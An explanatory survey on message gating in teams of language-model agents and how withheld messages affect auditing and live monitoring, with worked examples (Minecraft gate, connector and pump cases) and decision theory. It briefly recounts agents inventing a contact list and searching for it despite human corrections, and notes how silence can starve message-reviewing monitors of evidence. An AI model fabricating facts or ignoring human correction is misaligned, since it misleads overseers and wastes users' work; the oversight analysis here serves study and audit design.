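# Message gating and auditability in multi-agent AI systems

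## Messages, gates and the questions an auditor asks

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI agents that share a task and affect one another's work. The agents discussed here run on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and coordinate largely by sending each other messages. Messages take money and time, so engineers have begun to place a gate between an agent and the message channel. A gate is a rule or model that decides, whenever the agent could send a message, whether it does. A cost-sensitive gate lets a message through only when its expected benefit to the team outweighs the money and time it takes. This can make a team cheaper to run, and sometimes better at its task. But the gate may also hold back messages that a person would need later to work out what the team decided and why.

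### A team and its gate

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, defines an agent as a language model inside software that runs a loop of planning a step, acting with the available tools and observing the outcome. Two or more agents form a multi-agent system once they can affect what each other does or knows. The link between them may be a message in ordinary English, a structured call from one program to another, or a folder that both read and write.

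Claude Code, a programming agent, can run as such a team. Anthropic's documentation for this experimental feature, *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, describes a lead session that starts several teammates and gives them work. Each teammate has its own context window, the text that a model can take into account at one time. A teammate starts with the project's standing instructions and a prompt from the lead, but not the lead's conversation. No other agent has access to what the teammate learns after that until it sends the information to someone or writes it where others can look. An agent's private state is everything it has observed, stored or inferred but not sent to the others.

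Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers and other firms, and found that as of mid-2026 few organisations connected agents to one another on purpose. Programming tools were the main exception.

Messages burden a multi-agent system partly because agents reread them. Models read and write in tokens, which are pieces of words, and every token takes computation. According to Huang, Wu and Zhang (2026) in *What Should Agents Say?*, a message usually enters a shared history that every later agent processes again, so a long message adds computation at each turn and may help fill the context window before the task ends. They compared five ways of passing on an agent's output. Forwarding all of it consistently used many tokens and rarely gave the best results. Their own method, which trims each message to an action, the evidence behind it and its result, cut token use by 38.7% on average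 while keeping or improving performance. An agent that stops to deal with a message also suspends its own plan. This is one reason Jian, Li and colleagues (2026) keep the channel closed by default in *Gated Coordination for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration in Minecraft Game*.

A gate can prevent a message from being sent at all, unlike trimming, which still leaves one at every turn. The gate in *Cost-Effective Communication* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is an auction in which agents bid for the right to speak. Each bid depends on the message's predicted value and length, and an agent stays silent if its message looks no better than that round's average.

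Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, give an example in which one agent knows which connector a customer ordered and another knows which connector arrived. Neither can tell alone whether the two match. If there are two equally likely types, and the type that arrived is independent of the type ordered, each agent should put the chance of a match at 50% whichever type it has seen. The agents therefore learn nothing by sharing their estimates, but they can determine whether the connectors match by sharing the types they saw.

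The original example has no gate, but suppose the delivery agent had one. The agent reads that type B arrived, and its gate scores that message as not worth sending because most deliveries are correct. The order agent receives no message and closes the order, and a week later the customer complains. "Type B arrived" is a withheld message, meaning information that an agent had and could have sent but that its gate held back.

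Silence is the broader term, covering any moment when an agent could have sent a message but didn't, for whatever reason. The delivery agent might never have opened the delivery note, or the software might have failed. In Claude Code, for example, a full disk can stop a message from reaching the recipient's mailbox, and the sender gets an error. The order agent can't tell all these cases apart.

### Three records

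Whoever investigates the complaint will ask for "the logs", and that word covers at least three different things.

The channel log records the messages that agents sent to each other. Claude Code's nearest equivalent is a set of mailbox files, one for each agent. In the connector case, the channel log has no entry from the delivery agent.

A local log is the record that an agent, or the software around it, keeps of its own inputs, state and actions, whether or not it sent them. Claude Code writes a transcript of each session, which according to Anthropic includes everything that passes through a tool, such as file contents and command output. The delivery agent's transcript would therefore contain the delivery note, which shows that type B arrived. But local logs may not be kept. Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days by default, and users can shorten that to one day or turn transcripts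 off. They have good reason to, because the files are unencrypted and include any password that a command prints.

Even a complete transcript is only a record of private state. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that a model's written reasoning can differ from the strategy it acts on, but they still count it among the best tools for understanding an agent's decisions.

The gate log records each gating decision with its inputs, score, threshold and outcome. In the connector case, one line would be enough to record that the message about type B scored 0.2 against a threshold of 0.5 and was held back. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) describes a similar log, in which a coordinating agent rules on proposals from other agents. Whenever it declines a proposal, it records the refusal and the rule that the proposal would have broken, and these entries cannot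 be deleted. The proposals are for changes to a shared state rather than messages, but the entries have the form a gate log needs because they record that something did not happen and why.

A gate stops a message from reaching another agent and so keeps it out of the channel log. Whether it also removes evidence depends on the local log and the gate log. If the delivery agent's transcript survives, it still shows that type B arrived, however strict the gate was, but that information is lost if the operator keeps only the channel log. An open channel doesn't guarantee good evidence either. If both agents had freely sent their estimates, the channel log would contain two entries of "50%" and still no connector type.

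Messages are a small part of the record a team of agents leaves. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists them beside instructions, search queries, retrieved documents, tool calls and their outputs, memory operations and several other kinds of trace. Agents also influence each other without messages. Reid and colleagues recount an episode from the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a chat and a file system. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When it told Claude Sonnet to look the list up, Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, and every agent that later came across the file treated it as proof that the list was real. Four agents searched for four days, while humans repeatedly told them there was no such list. A channel log would contain the original request, but it would not show how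 the file kept the agents believing in the list.

### Four audit questions

An auditor is a person or tool that reconstructs what a team did from the surviving records. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three terms that people often use interchangeably. Accountability means that an auditor can determine whether a system complied with policy and can assign responsibility for violations. Auditability, which makes accountability possible, means that the system leaves enough trustworthy evidence to answer an auditor's questions. Auditing means using that evidence to reconstruct behaviour, check it against policy and assign responsibility. The paper also divides auditability into five dimensions, which range from the recovery of actions to the integrity of the record.

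Since auditability is relative to the questions, it helps to fix them. A gated team raises four:

1. What did the team do?
2. What did the receiving agent know when it acted?
3. What did the silent agent know when it stayed silent?
4. Did the gate follow its rule, and was that rule acceptable?

"Know" is shorthand in these questions for having the information in the context window or in storage within reach.

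Most of what the team did consists of actions, such as closing an order, editing a file or paying a refund. These actions leave traces in tools and databases even when the agents exchange no messages, so a message gate need not affect those traces.

It is harder to establish what the receiving agent knew. The channel log lists the messages that reached it, but the agent may also have read files or misread what it received. In one experiment, Chu and Shen gave a model a complete table of 1,024 entries, and it answered 22 of 25 lookup questions correctly. When allowed more reasoning, it answered all 25. An auditor who saw only that the table had arrived would credit the model with knowledge it failed to use. In Claude Code, when a teammate asks the lead to approve a plan, the software grants approval at once without the lead reviewing it, so a logged approval is not evidence that the lead considered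 the plan. Reid and colleagues recommend logging what each agent inferred from a message as well as what it received.

The channel log alone doesn't show what the silent agent knew. It has the same gap whether a delivery agent read the note and held back or never opened it, though the fault lies in a different place in each case. Nian and colleagues meet the same ambiguity when they measure how much of a run a record covers. Their measure does not distinguish a phase that never occurred from one that occurred but wasn't recorded, which they leave as an open problem. One remedy they suggest is to mark explicitly where each phase begins and ends.

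Auditing a gate involves checking whether it followed its rule and judging whether that rule was acceptable. The first task means comparing a score with a threshold. Nian and colleagues prove that if a record leaves out a field that a policy check requires, the verdict is undecidable, however many events the log contains. A gate log with scores but no thresholds would have this defect. In the auction of Fan and colleagues, a bid depends on how a message compares with the others in its round, so checking one agent's silence requires the scores of every agent in that round. People have to decide whether the rule was acceptable. A gate can apply its rule correctly and still hold back a warning if its designers counted only success at the task as a benefit.

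Official guidance already leans towards recording more than messages. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log an agent's inputs, tool calls, reasoning and rejected plans. For teams of agents, it makes the operator of the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents, responsible for keeping the trail coherent. The operator will often control the gate as well.

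The auditor may be an AI agent. *EAIR* (2026), a work on the risks of agent teams in companies, ran one over 100 outside traces from seven frameworks. The agent filed findings on 29 of them, each citing a recorded step and a verbatim quotation. This practice helps prevent invented evidence, but it also means that a withheld message can support a finding only if some log other than the channel log contains it. The other 71 traces got reports with no finding, which could mean either that nothing went wrong or that the record was too thin to show a problem.

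### Auditing afterwards and watching live

An audit takes place after a run, when someone can collect every surviving log, while live monitoring has less information available. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for methods that catch agent failures, distinguishes what is available before, during and after a run. Before the run, only the declared configuration is available. For a gated team, that could include the gate's rule, so a reviewer can start to assess whether the rule is acceptable before any agent has acted. During the run, a monitor has a growing part of the trace but not the outcome.

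A live monitor may also have access only to the messages agents send each other. In one of Claude Code's permission modes, for example, a classifier reviews each message between agents before delivery and can block it. The classifier has nothing to review when an agent sends nothing, so a strict gate could deprive this kind of monitor of evidence that a later auditor could still find in the transcripts, provided they survive. Some monitors can see more, since a Claude Code user can open a teammate agent's transcript while it works. But agents produce text faster than people can read it, and Reid and colleagues write that reviewers then tend to trust the output too much and that repeated requests for approval wear them down until they approve by reflex.

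### Two opposed expectations

A team that sends fewer messages might be expected to leave fewer traces and be harder to audit. *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (2025), a review of trust and security in agent teams, calls for a log of every decision, action, plan and message between agents, with each hand-off open to later review. Messages are arguably especially useful to an auditor because a sender writes them for a reader who lacks its context, as an auditor does. Without a message, the same information may be scattered across a long transcript or missing altogether. Reid and colleagues list this scattering as a risk factor because no single record then holds all the information. They also cite an empirical study in which about a third of multi-agent system failures came from poor coordination between agents, including withholding information.

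Fewer messages might instead make the record shorter and clearer. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) observe in *LEDGER* that current tools show an agent's actions in fine detail but leave reviewers to work out which of them matter for a given conclusion. If a gate passes only the messages likely to change what the team does, the channel log should come closer to a list of decision points. The Minecraft system of Jian and colleagues partly does this by barring casual chat and empty ready-checks and requiring every public message to correspond to a possible change in the state of the task.

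Which side is right depends on how much information survives outside the channel log, and on whether messages of little use to the team are also of little use to the auditor. Both vary from one system to another, and those who expect gating to produce a clearer record take the second for granted. Nobody appears to have tested the question directly by having one team do the same work under a loose gate and then a strict one, while auditors answer the same questions from each set of records. The results would need careful interpretation because, as Zhao and colleagues warn, a poor score can come from either a thin record or a weak auditing method.

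## How a cost-sensitive gate decides what to send

Jian and colleagues built their gate for agents that construct buildings together in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and place blocks. They published its formula, weights and thresholds, so readers can trace a decision from start to finish and see what evidence each step could leave.

### From a blocked step to a decision

Each agent starts out working alone. Software checks its progress for a fixed set of construction problems, such as a missing material or a step that depends on unfinished work, and the gate runs only when the software finds one. This saves computation and avoids interrupting the agent, but the gate never evaluates information that arrives when the agent isn't blocked. In the connector example, the delivery agent can carry on after reading that type B arrived. A gate of this design would therefore never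 score that message, and even a complete gate log would have no entry for it.

When the software does find a problem, fixed rules settle the obvious cases. Jian and colleagues give two examples: a fault that the agent can repair immediately, and a blocked step that is critical to the build. The remaining cases get a score:

S = wC·C + wR·R + wI·I − wL·L − wH·H

Each capital letter on the right is a feature of the situation, scored as a whole number from 0 to 3, and each w is that feature's weight. Three features count towards asking a teammate for help and two count against it.

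| Feature | Weight | Value of 0 | Value of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticality (C) | +4 | Nothing later in the build depends on the blocked step | No other work can start until someone resolves it |
| Coordination advantage (R) | +2 | No teammate is within 50 blocks, or none has the material to spare | A teammate within 10 blocks has the item ready to drop |
| Downstream impact (I) | +2 | Only this agent's next actions are delayed | All agents have to stop |
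| Local recoverability (L) | −2 | The agent cannot obtain the resource itself | The material is lying nearby or in an adjacent chest |
| History penalty (H) | −1 | Nobody has yet asked about this step | A teammate has just replied that it cannot supply the item |

Ordinary code assigns these values, without a language model. The scale is coarse because estimates of what is happening in the game are noisy. Jian and colleagues found the weights by trying combinations on recorded runs.

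With these weights, S can range from −9 to 24. The gate rescales S to between 0 and 1 by adding 9 and dividing by 33, then compares the result with thresholds of 0.40 and 0.50, which correspond to 4.2 and 7.5 on the original scale. Since S is always a whole number, the agent stays silent at 4 or less and asks for help at 8 or more. Only scores of 5, 6 and 7 go to a language model judge.

Suppose an agent lacks oak planks for a wall block that supports a window. Only the window depends on the block, so C is 1. A teammate nearby has logs but no planks (R = 1), and the delay holds up nobody else (I = 0). The agent has logs of its own and a crafting table close by (L = 2), and nobody has asked about this step before (H = 0). The score is

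S = 4×1 + 2×1 + 2×0 − 2×2 − 1×0 = 2,

or 0.33 after rescaling. The agent makes the planks itself and its teammates hear nothing about it.

Now suppose the agent lacks a redstone repeater, a part for the game's electrical circuits, and the whole team is waiting for it (C = 3, I = 3). The agent has no way to make one (L = 0), a teammate within reach has a spare (R = 2), and nobody has asked yet (H = 0). This time

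S = 4×3 + 2×2 + 2×3 − 2×0 − 1×0 = 22,

or 0.94 after rescaling, and the gate opens the channel.

Jian and colleagues use a missing repeater, with the same values for C, I and L, as a case study. They describe it as an ambiguous case that the judge had to settle, but it is not ambiguous under their published weights. Even if no teammate could help and the history penalty were at its maximum, the score would be 15, or 0.73 after rescaling, well above the upper threshold. The case may come from an earlier version of the gate. Either way, an auditor working from the published rule would get the right outcome but misdescribe how the gate reached it.

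The judge receives a structured card with the feature values and the possible actions. Jian and colleagues leave out the agent's conversation so that it can't distract the judge from the question. The judge returns a confidence score and a decision to stay local or escalate. Each judgement takes about 145 tokens. In tests, 18.5% of problems reached the judge.

If the gate escalates a problem, the agent can send only commands in a fixed format, such as a request for a material, and the channel closes once the teammates settle the request or time runs out. If the gate keeps the problem local, a program looks for a way to craft, smelt or collect what is missing, and replans if that fails. It can also skip the step if other work can go ahead.

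When a teammate replies that it can't supply the item, the agent goes back to solving the problem alone, its history penalty rises, and a cooldown stops it from asking about that type of problem for a while. The penalty alone would be too weak, because it subtracts at most 3 points and the repeater request would still score at least 15. If the record didn't show the cooldown, an auditor who saw that the agent stayed silent at a score of 15 would conclude that the gate had broken its own rule.

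### What the gate did for the team

Jian and colleagues added their gate and its separate memories to two existing Minecraft systems. In MindCraft, agents chat freely and announce a problem as soon as they meet one. In VillagerAgent, a central planner divides up the work. Agents rarely need each other in either system's standard tasks because materials are plentiful, so the researchers built harder versions.

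The custom MindCraft set has 200 episodes, made from 40 building templates with five random variations each. Teams have two agents in 120 episodes and three in the rest. In 50 episodes the agent can solve the problem alone, in 50 only a teammate has the missing item, in 50 both options are plausible, and in 50 the script makes the request for help fail. For VillagerAgent, the researchers split the materials among the agents and switched off the automatic sharing of inventories and positions. They calibrated the gate on some of the MindCraft templates and tested it on others.

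To find out which parts mattered, they added them to MindCraft one at a time:

| Version | Messages | Task success | Actions taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original MindCraft | 78 | 21.5% | 184 |
| Private and public memory kept apart, no gate | 66 | 23.3% | 172 |
| Fixed rules added | 51 | 27.5% | 156 |
| Score added | 14 | 31.4% | 141 |
| Judge added | 11 | 32.8% | 134 |

"Task success" measures how closely the finished structure matches the blueprint, block by block, so 32.8% doesn't mean a third of the builds succeeded. The gate's score accounts for most of the fall in messages, and the judge adds little. Replacing GPT-4o as the judge with the much smaller Llama-3-8B lowered task success only to 31.6%. The gate also depends on keeping private and public information in separate memories. When the researchers merged the two but kept all the gate's parts, agents sent 42 messages and task success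 fell to 27.1%.

On the custom VillagerAgent tasks, the full design raised task success from 22.0% to 34.6% and cut the number of actions from 145 to 92. Success was still 33.6% when the researchers reused the MindCraft weights and thresholds without retuning them. On the standard tasks, where agents depend less on each other, success rose less, from 31.1% to 35.7% in MindCraft and from 36.5% to 42.8% in VillagerAgent.

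The agents ran on GPT-4o in MindCraft and on a November 2023 version of GPT-4 in VillagerAgent. Both models are far behind those of late 2026. A stronger model might send fewer unnecessary messages without a gate, which would shrink the gains from gating.

Making the gate stricter can lower task success. Raising the weight of the history penalty from 1 to 4 reduced the rate of unnecessary requests, where the agent could have solved the problem alone, from 16.0% to 12.1%. But task success dropped to 24.2%, the lowest of any weighting tested, because agents failed to ask for help they needed. Ignoring local recoverability raised the rate of unnecessary requests to 45.2% and also lowered task success, to 25.5%. Sending every problem to the judge didn't help either. Task success was 30.5%, and each episode used about 9,500 tokens instead of 1,400.

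Jian and colleagues count unnecessary requests but not necessary requests that the gate held back. Those errors appear only indirectly, as lower task success or unresolved problems. They matter more to an auditor, because unnecessary requests are at least visible in the channel log.

### What the design keeps and discards

The private state in this design has five parts:

- the agent's inventory
- its current task and what the task still lacks
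- its position and work area
- any current blockage, with the recovery or cooldown under way
- a short history of actions whose outcomes the game has confirmed

Software updates these entries at set events, such as the end of an action or the start of a recovery. Jian and colleagues leave out a running reasoning trace because a language model's free-form notes can contain invented facts, which would later mislead the agent.

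This gives an auditor a limited but fairly reliable source. It would show that the agent lacked planks and then made some, but not which alternatives the model considered. The state is also a working memory with a short history, so older entries will be missing by the end of a long build unless the operator saves successive copies.

Even a saved copy of the agent's private state may not be enough to check the score, because coordination advantage depends on teammates' inventories, which that state leaves out. An auditor would have to combine several agents' logs from the same moment or rely on a gate log that had stored the feature values.

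Requests that pass the gate leave a much better record than those it holds back. Each public entry gives the sender, the receiver, the item, the quantity, a reason tag and the time. It leaves out the agent's private deliberation, which Huang and colleagues also keep out of the channel in their method. The design of Jian and colleagues has no equivalent entry for held requests. When the gate decides, the software already has the five feature values, the score, the thresholds and, in close cases, the judge's card and answer, so storing them would require no extra model call. The judge's part in the decision would still be hard to explain, because the judge gives a confidence score but no reason.

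The gate's training target also leaves out the auditor. Jian and colleagues chose the weights and thresholds that maximise the average of

task success − λ1·(local recovery time) − λ2·(fruitless requests) − λ3·(tokens used by the judge),

where each λ sets how heavily a cost counts. Nothing in this objective rewards a usable record. A fruitless request is one that yields nothing for the task, so a message that would help only a later investigator counts as a cost, and calibration pushes the gate to suppress it.

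The researchers needed more evidence than the agents kept. They calibrated the gate on recorded runs, and to count unnecessary requests they had to work out what the agent could have done at the time. A company that deployed such a gate after calibration would have no similar reason to keep those records.

### Where other designs stop a message

Other systems also weigh the benefit of communication against its cost. *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (2026), for example, describes a selector that chooses communication actions by their estimated gain, their cost and the burden of following the protocol. Designs differ in how far a message gets before being stopped, which affects what an auditor could recover.

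In DALA, an auction designed by Fan and colleagues, each agent drafts its message before it bids. A trained network predicts how much the message would help the team. The bid is the number of standard deviations by which this prediction exceeds the round's average, divided by the message's length. The auctioneer picks the set of messages with the highest total bid that fits the round's token budget. During training, each winner receives a penalty equal to the value its message displaced, which discourages agents from bidding high for messages of little use. The auction can also pass a shortened message, either a summary or a few keywords.

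Since the draft exists before the auction, an operator could store the full text of every withheld message along with its predicted value, its bid and the winning set. Those records would also distinguish two cases that look identical in the channel log, an agent that bid zero and an agent that made a good bid but lost because its message didn't fit the budget.

The budget has a large effect on how much agents send. Fan and colleagues tested DALA on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with budgets of one million and 100,000 tokens. Agents stayed silent 3% to 6% of the time with the large budget, depending on the subject, and 33% to 40% with the small one. With the small budget, nearly half of the outputs on science and maths questions contained only keywords.

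The low silence rates are hard to reconcile with the bidding formula. In any round, at least one message must be at or below the average, so at least one agent bids zero and stays silent. A silence rate of 3% would require more than thirty agents. As with the repeater, the published rule doesn't fully explain the reported behaviour, so an auditor would need the recorded bids.

In *Cut the Crap*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2024) remove links between agents instead of judging single messages. They had found that randomly deleting 10% to 30% of the links among four agents could improve results on MMLU by up to 2.83%. Their method, AgentPrune, gives every link a weight and adjusts it over a few rounds, favouring task success and a simple pattern of connections. It then removes the lowest-weighted links and keeps the network fixed. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, AgentPrune cut the cost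 of running GPTSwarm, an existing five-agent system, from $234.76 to $57.17, while accuracy rose from 89.7% to 90.6%.

AgentPrune doesn't make decisions about individual messages, so there are no such decisions to log. The only explanation for an unsent message is a set of link weights learned before the message existed. If an agent later discovers something unusual, it can't send the discovery over a missing link, however important the discovery is. The agents' local logs could still hold everything the missing links would have carried, because agents keep writing their outputs. When the researchers added AgentPrune to AutoGen, another agent framework, the agents read less on GSM8K but wrote 16% more.

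This matters most when someone has tampered with an agent. In tests where an attacker altered agents' instructions, AgentPrune raised a fully connected team's accuracy from 78.4% to 83.9%. The researchers credit it with removing malicious messages, which are the ones an investigator would want to read.

The investigator would also need a list of the links that AgentPrune kept. According to *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026), traces from teams of language-model agents may not record who could talk to whom. Without the system's configuration, the investigator has to infer the links from the messages that agents exchanged, and can't distinguish a link that AgentPrune removed from one that no agent used.

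More evidence disappears when a method removes whole agents. *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the logged inputs and outputs for an arithmetic problem about painting rooms, before and after pruning. Before pruning, four agents reach the answer 49, one of them by subtracting the time already spent from the total time. Pruning removes that agent, and the other three still reach 49, but the record no longer includes a separate calculation that could have exposed an error in theirs.

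*Learning Who Talks to Whom* (Li, Yu et al., 2026) describes a system that deactivates agents during a task. In each round, a small trained network chooses one of six actions for each agent. Four actions open links for sending or receiving messages, with either all other agents or selected ones. "Solo" lets the agent produce an answer for the final decision but send nothing to its teammates. "Off" cancels both the messages and the call to the language model. An agent set to solo or off stops communicating for the rest of the task, and the task ends early once most agents have done so.

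This scheduler raised average accuracy over nine benchmarks by 3.2 points with one language model and 6.2 points with another, compared with an earlier scheduler, while using about 15% and 14% fewer tokens, respectively. It turned agents off far more often on tasks where communication hardly helped. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it chose "off" 21.3% of the time on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, but only 4.2% on HotpotQA, where agents must combine facts from several documents.

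An operator can store a solo agent's answer, but an agent that is off leaves no reasoning for that round because the model never ran. If it was off from the start, it had no findings to withhold, so an auditor can quickly establish what it knew. The auditor can't tell from any log whether it would have caught a teammate's mistake. The operator could record the scheduler's inputs, but these encode only the task, the agent's identity, whether it has answered, its number of links and the tokens the team has used, not what the agent has found.

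*VIL2C* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for handling messages that arrive late over a wireless network. The agents are small neural networks that learn to play games by trial and error, not language models. The method defines a message's value as how much it changes the receiver's choice of action, divided by the delay. Senders give more bandwidth and power to the messages likely to be most valuable. The receiver updates its choice as each message arrives, and once it is sure enough, it acts and signals the other senders to stop.

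A log kept by the sender would record that it stopped transmitting, but not which earlier messages had made the receiver confident. It might not contain a value for the message either. The sender can't easily predict the receiver's response, so a trained network sets bandwidth and power directly during play. Even if the log kept every message, a person couldn't simply read them, because they are numerical codes that the agents learned for themselves.

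The main experiments on these five designs don't measure auditability. The DALA, AgentPrune and role-aware scheduler studies report accuracy and token use, and the VIL2C study reports rewards and win rates. Jian and colleagues came closest to producing the material for an audit test, because they ran the same kinds of task under gates of different strictness. They compared task success and cost across those runs, but had no auditor try to reconstruct the team's decisions from the records.

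## What a message is worth to the team

The Minecraft gate scores a request from five features of the situation, and the DALA auction uses a trained network to predict how much a message will help. The score and the prediction are both proxies for what decision theory calls the value of information, which is how much learning something before making a decision is expected to improve that decision. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out the idea in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), and Ronald Howard developed it in *Information Value Theory* (1966).

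### From the definition to a rule

Suppose someone has to choose an action a without knowing the state of the world Y, and L(a, Y) is the loss that results. With no further information, the best choice is the action with the lowest expected loss. Someone who can learn X first can choose the best action for each value that X might take. The value of X is the difference between the two expected losses:

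V(X) = min_a E[L(a, Y)] − E[min_a E[L(a, Y) | X]]

Here E is an average weighted by probability, min_a picks the action with the lowest loss, and "| X" means "given X".

For a perfect reasoner, V(X) is never negative, because the reasoner can always ignore X and act as before. V(X) is zero if nothing X could reveal would change the action, so information can be true, relevant and surprising and still have no value for a particular decision. *Prospective Interpretation Risk* (Yang, Deen and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a model that can pay to find out which other model will read its message. The answer may identify the reader with near certainty, but it is worth nothing if the sender would choose the same wording whatever the answer.

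Sending a message that costs c lowers the team's total expected loss only when the message's value exceeds c. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives this as a working rule for teams of language-model agents, where c is the message's length in tokens times the price per token.

A gate usually applies the rule after the sender has observed X, so it must use the value of the particular message x. This value is the expected loss given x from what the receiver would do without the message, minus the expected loss given x from what it would do after reading it.

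### A pump and two agents

Agent A reads a sensor on a pump at the start of each shift, and agent B decides whether to run the pump or stop it. Running a faulty pump costs 100. Stopping costs 20 whether or not there is a fault, so B should stop only if the chance of a fault is above 20%. A message from A to B costs 2.

| Reading | Shifts | Faults | Chance of a fault | Expected loss if B runs | Loss if B stops |
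|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong warning | 100 | 60 | 60% | 60 | 20 |
| Weak warning | 200 | 30 | 15% | 15 | 20 |
| Normal | 700 | 10 | 1.4% | 1.4 | 20 |
| All shifts | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 10 | 20 |

If A never sends anything, B knows only that one shift in ten has a fault. B runs the pump every time, and the expected loss is 10 per shift.

If A sends every reading, B stops the pump after the 100 strong warnings, for a loss of 2,000, and runs it on the other 900 shifts. Faults on 40 of those shifts add a loss of 4,000. The total is 6,000, or 6 per shift, compared with 10 without the readings, so the readings are worth 4 per shift to the team. (A perfect fault detector would be worth 8, because the team would lose only 2 per shift.) Sending the messages adds 2 per shift, which brings the loss to 8.

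Now give A a gate. After a strong warning, B's loss would be 60 without the message and 20 with it, so the message is worth 40 and the gate sends it. After a weak warning B would run the pump with or without the message, so the message is worth nothing. The same is true of a normal reading. The gate sends 100 messages instead of 1,000:

| Policy | Messages | Loss from faults and stops | Cost of messages | Loss per shift |
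|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send nothing | 0 | 10,000 | 0 | 10 |
| Send everything | 1,000 | 6,000 | 2,000 | 8 |
| Gate | 100 | 6,000 | 200 | 6.2 |

The gate keeps the full benefit of the readings with a tenth of the communication. The weak warnings it withholds are still informative, since each one raises the estimated chance of a fault from 10% to 15%. An auditor might want those 200 warnings, but the team's loss function doesn't include the auditor's needs.

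The costs, as well as the readings, determine which messages the gate withholds. If stopping the pump cost 12 instead of 20, B should stop it after a weak warning, and the message would be worth 15 − 12 = 3. With the same sensor, the gate would then send all 200 weak warnings.

### One loss, several decision-makers

In Howard's definition, the same person learns something and then acts, but in the pump example A learns and B acts. Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner's team theory deals with several people who share one loss but hold different information. The aim is to find a rule for each member for what to do in every situation they might face. The best set of rules has the lowest expected loss for the team, and information is worth however much it lowers that loss.

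The agents have to choose their rules together. Suppose A reports weak warnings and normal readings but stays silent after a strong warning, and B stops the pump whenever it hears nothing. B still stops the pump at the right times, but A now sends 900 messages, and the loss is 7.8 per shift. Neither agent can reduce the loss alone. If A also reported strong warnings, the extra messages would add to the loss without changing what B does. If A stopped reporting normal readings, B would shut down a healthy pump. If B ran the pump when it heard nothing, it would run it after every strong warning. To reduce the loss to 6.2, they have to change both rules at once.

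In *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026) apply team theory to language-model agents. They separate information that the agents share, such as a common prompt, from private signals, such as the result of one agent's database query. They prove that a team can't do better than a single decision-maker who has all the same information and makes the best possible use of it. In the pump example, that decision-maker would lose 6 per shift, so the gated team, which loses 6.2, is close to the limit. The theorem also implies that a critic or reviewer who reads the same documents as everyone else brings the team no new information, though it can still help in practice because real models don't make the best possible use of what they read.

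For the same reason, a message to a real model can have negative value. *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* allows for this by subtracting a "protocol tax" from the gain, to cover the errors a message causes by distracting the receiver or being hard for it to use. The experiments measured how often a small Qwen model chose both the right target and the right type of action for its next step:

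| Test | No message | Message from a larger Qwen model | Message from the same small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextBench (finding relevant code) | 63.3% | 77.5% | 56.5% |
| ToolSandbox (using software tools) | 88.9% | 65.3% | 91.7% |

The larger model's messages helped on one test and did serious harm on the other. The small model's gain on ToolSandbox was two steps out of 72, which may be chance, but the larger model's messages led to a loss of 17 steps. A gate designed on the assumption that a message can at worst be useless would send these messages whenever the overhead was low enough.

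### Facts that are only useful together

Suppose a third agent in the connector example must either close the order or inspect it. Closing a mismatched order incurs a loss of 10, and inspecting incurs a loss of 4. The chance of a mismatch is 50%, so closing has an expected loss of 5. The agent therefore inspects and loses 4.

Knowing only one connector type leaves that chance unchanged, so a message that gives just one is worth nothing. If the agent knows both, it closes the order when the types match and inspects when they don't, which lowers the expected loss from 4 to 2. A message that gives both types is therefore worth 2.

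If each message carries a penalty of 0.5, the team should send both, but a gate that scores them one at a time sends neither because each fact has no value until the other has arrived.

Chu and Shen tested a harder version, in which an order and a product had to match on connector, capacity and temperature. When agents passed on only their own estimates of a match, the team got 44 of 60 cases right with each of the three language models tested. When a fixed rule forwarded the underlying facts instead, the team got all 60 right. The fixed rule had the advantage of forwarding facts without a check on whether each was useful by itself.

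### Why exact values are hard to compute

The pump example is easy because each shift has one reading, one possible message and one decision. Over many steps, the value of A's message depends on what B would do without it, which depends on everything B has seen and how B interprets A's earlier messages and silences. A's rule therefore has to cover every history A might have. Ten yes-or-no observations already make 1,024 possible histories, and the number of ways to assign "send" or "stay silent" to each of them has 309 digits. The best assignment also depends on B's rule, which is just as large.

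Computer scientists call this kind of problem a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) proves that solving it over a fixed number of steps is NEXP-complete for two or more agents. NEXP-complete problems are the hardest in a class that provably contains problems no algorithm can solve in polynomial time, so in the worst case the time needed grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size.

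According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), multi-agent problems are harder than single-agent ones because the agents lack a common belief about the world. If they made all their observations public, the problem would be no harder than one for a single decision-maker. Yet Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, found that allowing communication didn't reduce the worst-case difficulty of any class of problem they studied. The two results are compatible because they depend on whether messages carry a penalty. Without one, agents may as well share everything at every step, but with one, they have to work out when a message is worth sending, and that can be as hard as the original problem.

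### What myopic rules assume

Designers therefore use myopic rules, which calculate a message's value as if little or no communication will follow. In *Communication-Based Decomposition Mechanisms for Decentralized MDPs* (2011), Goldman and Zilberstein have agents assume they can communicate only once in the whole task. With each agent's other behaviour fixed in advance, this assumption makes the calculation possible in polynomial time.

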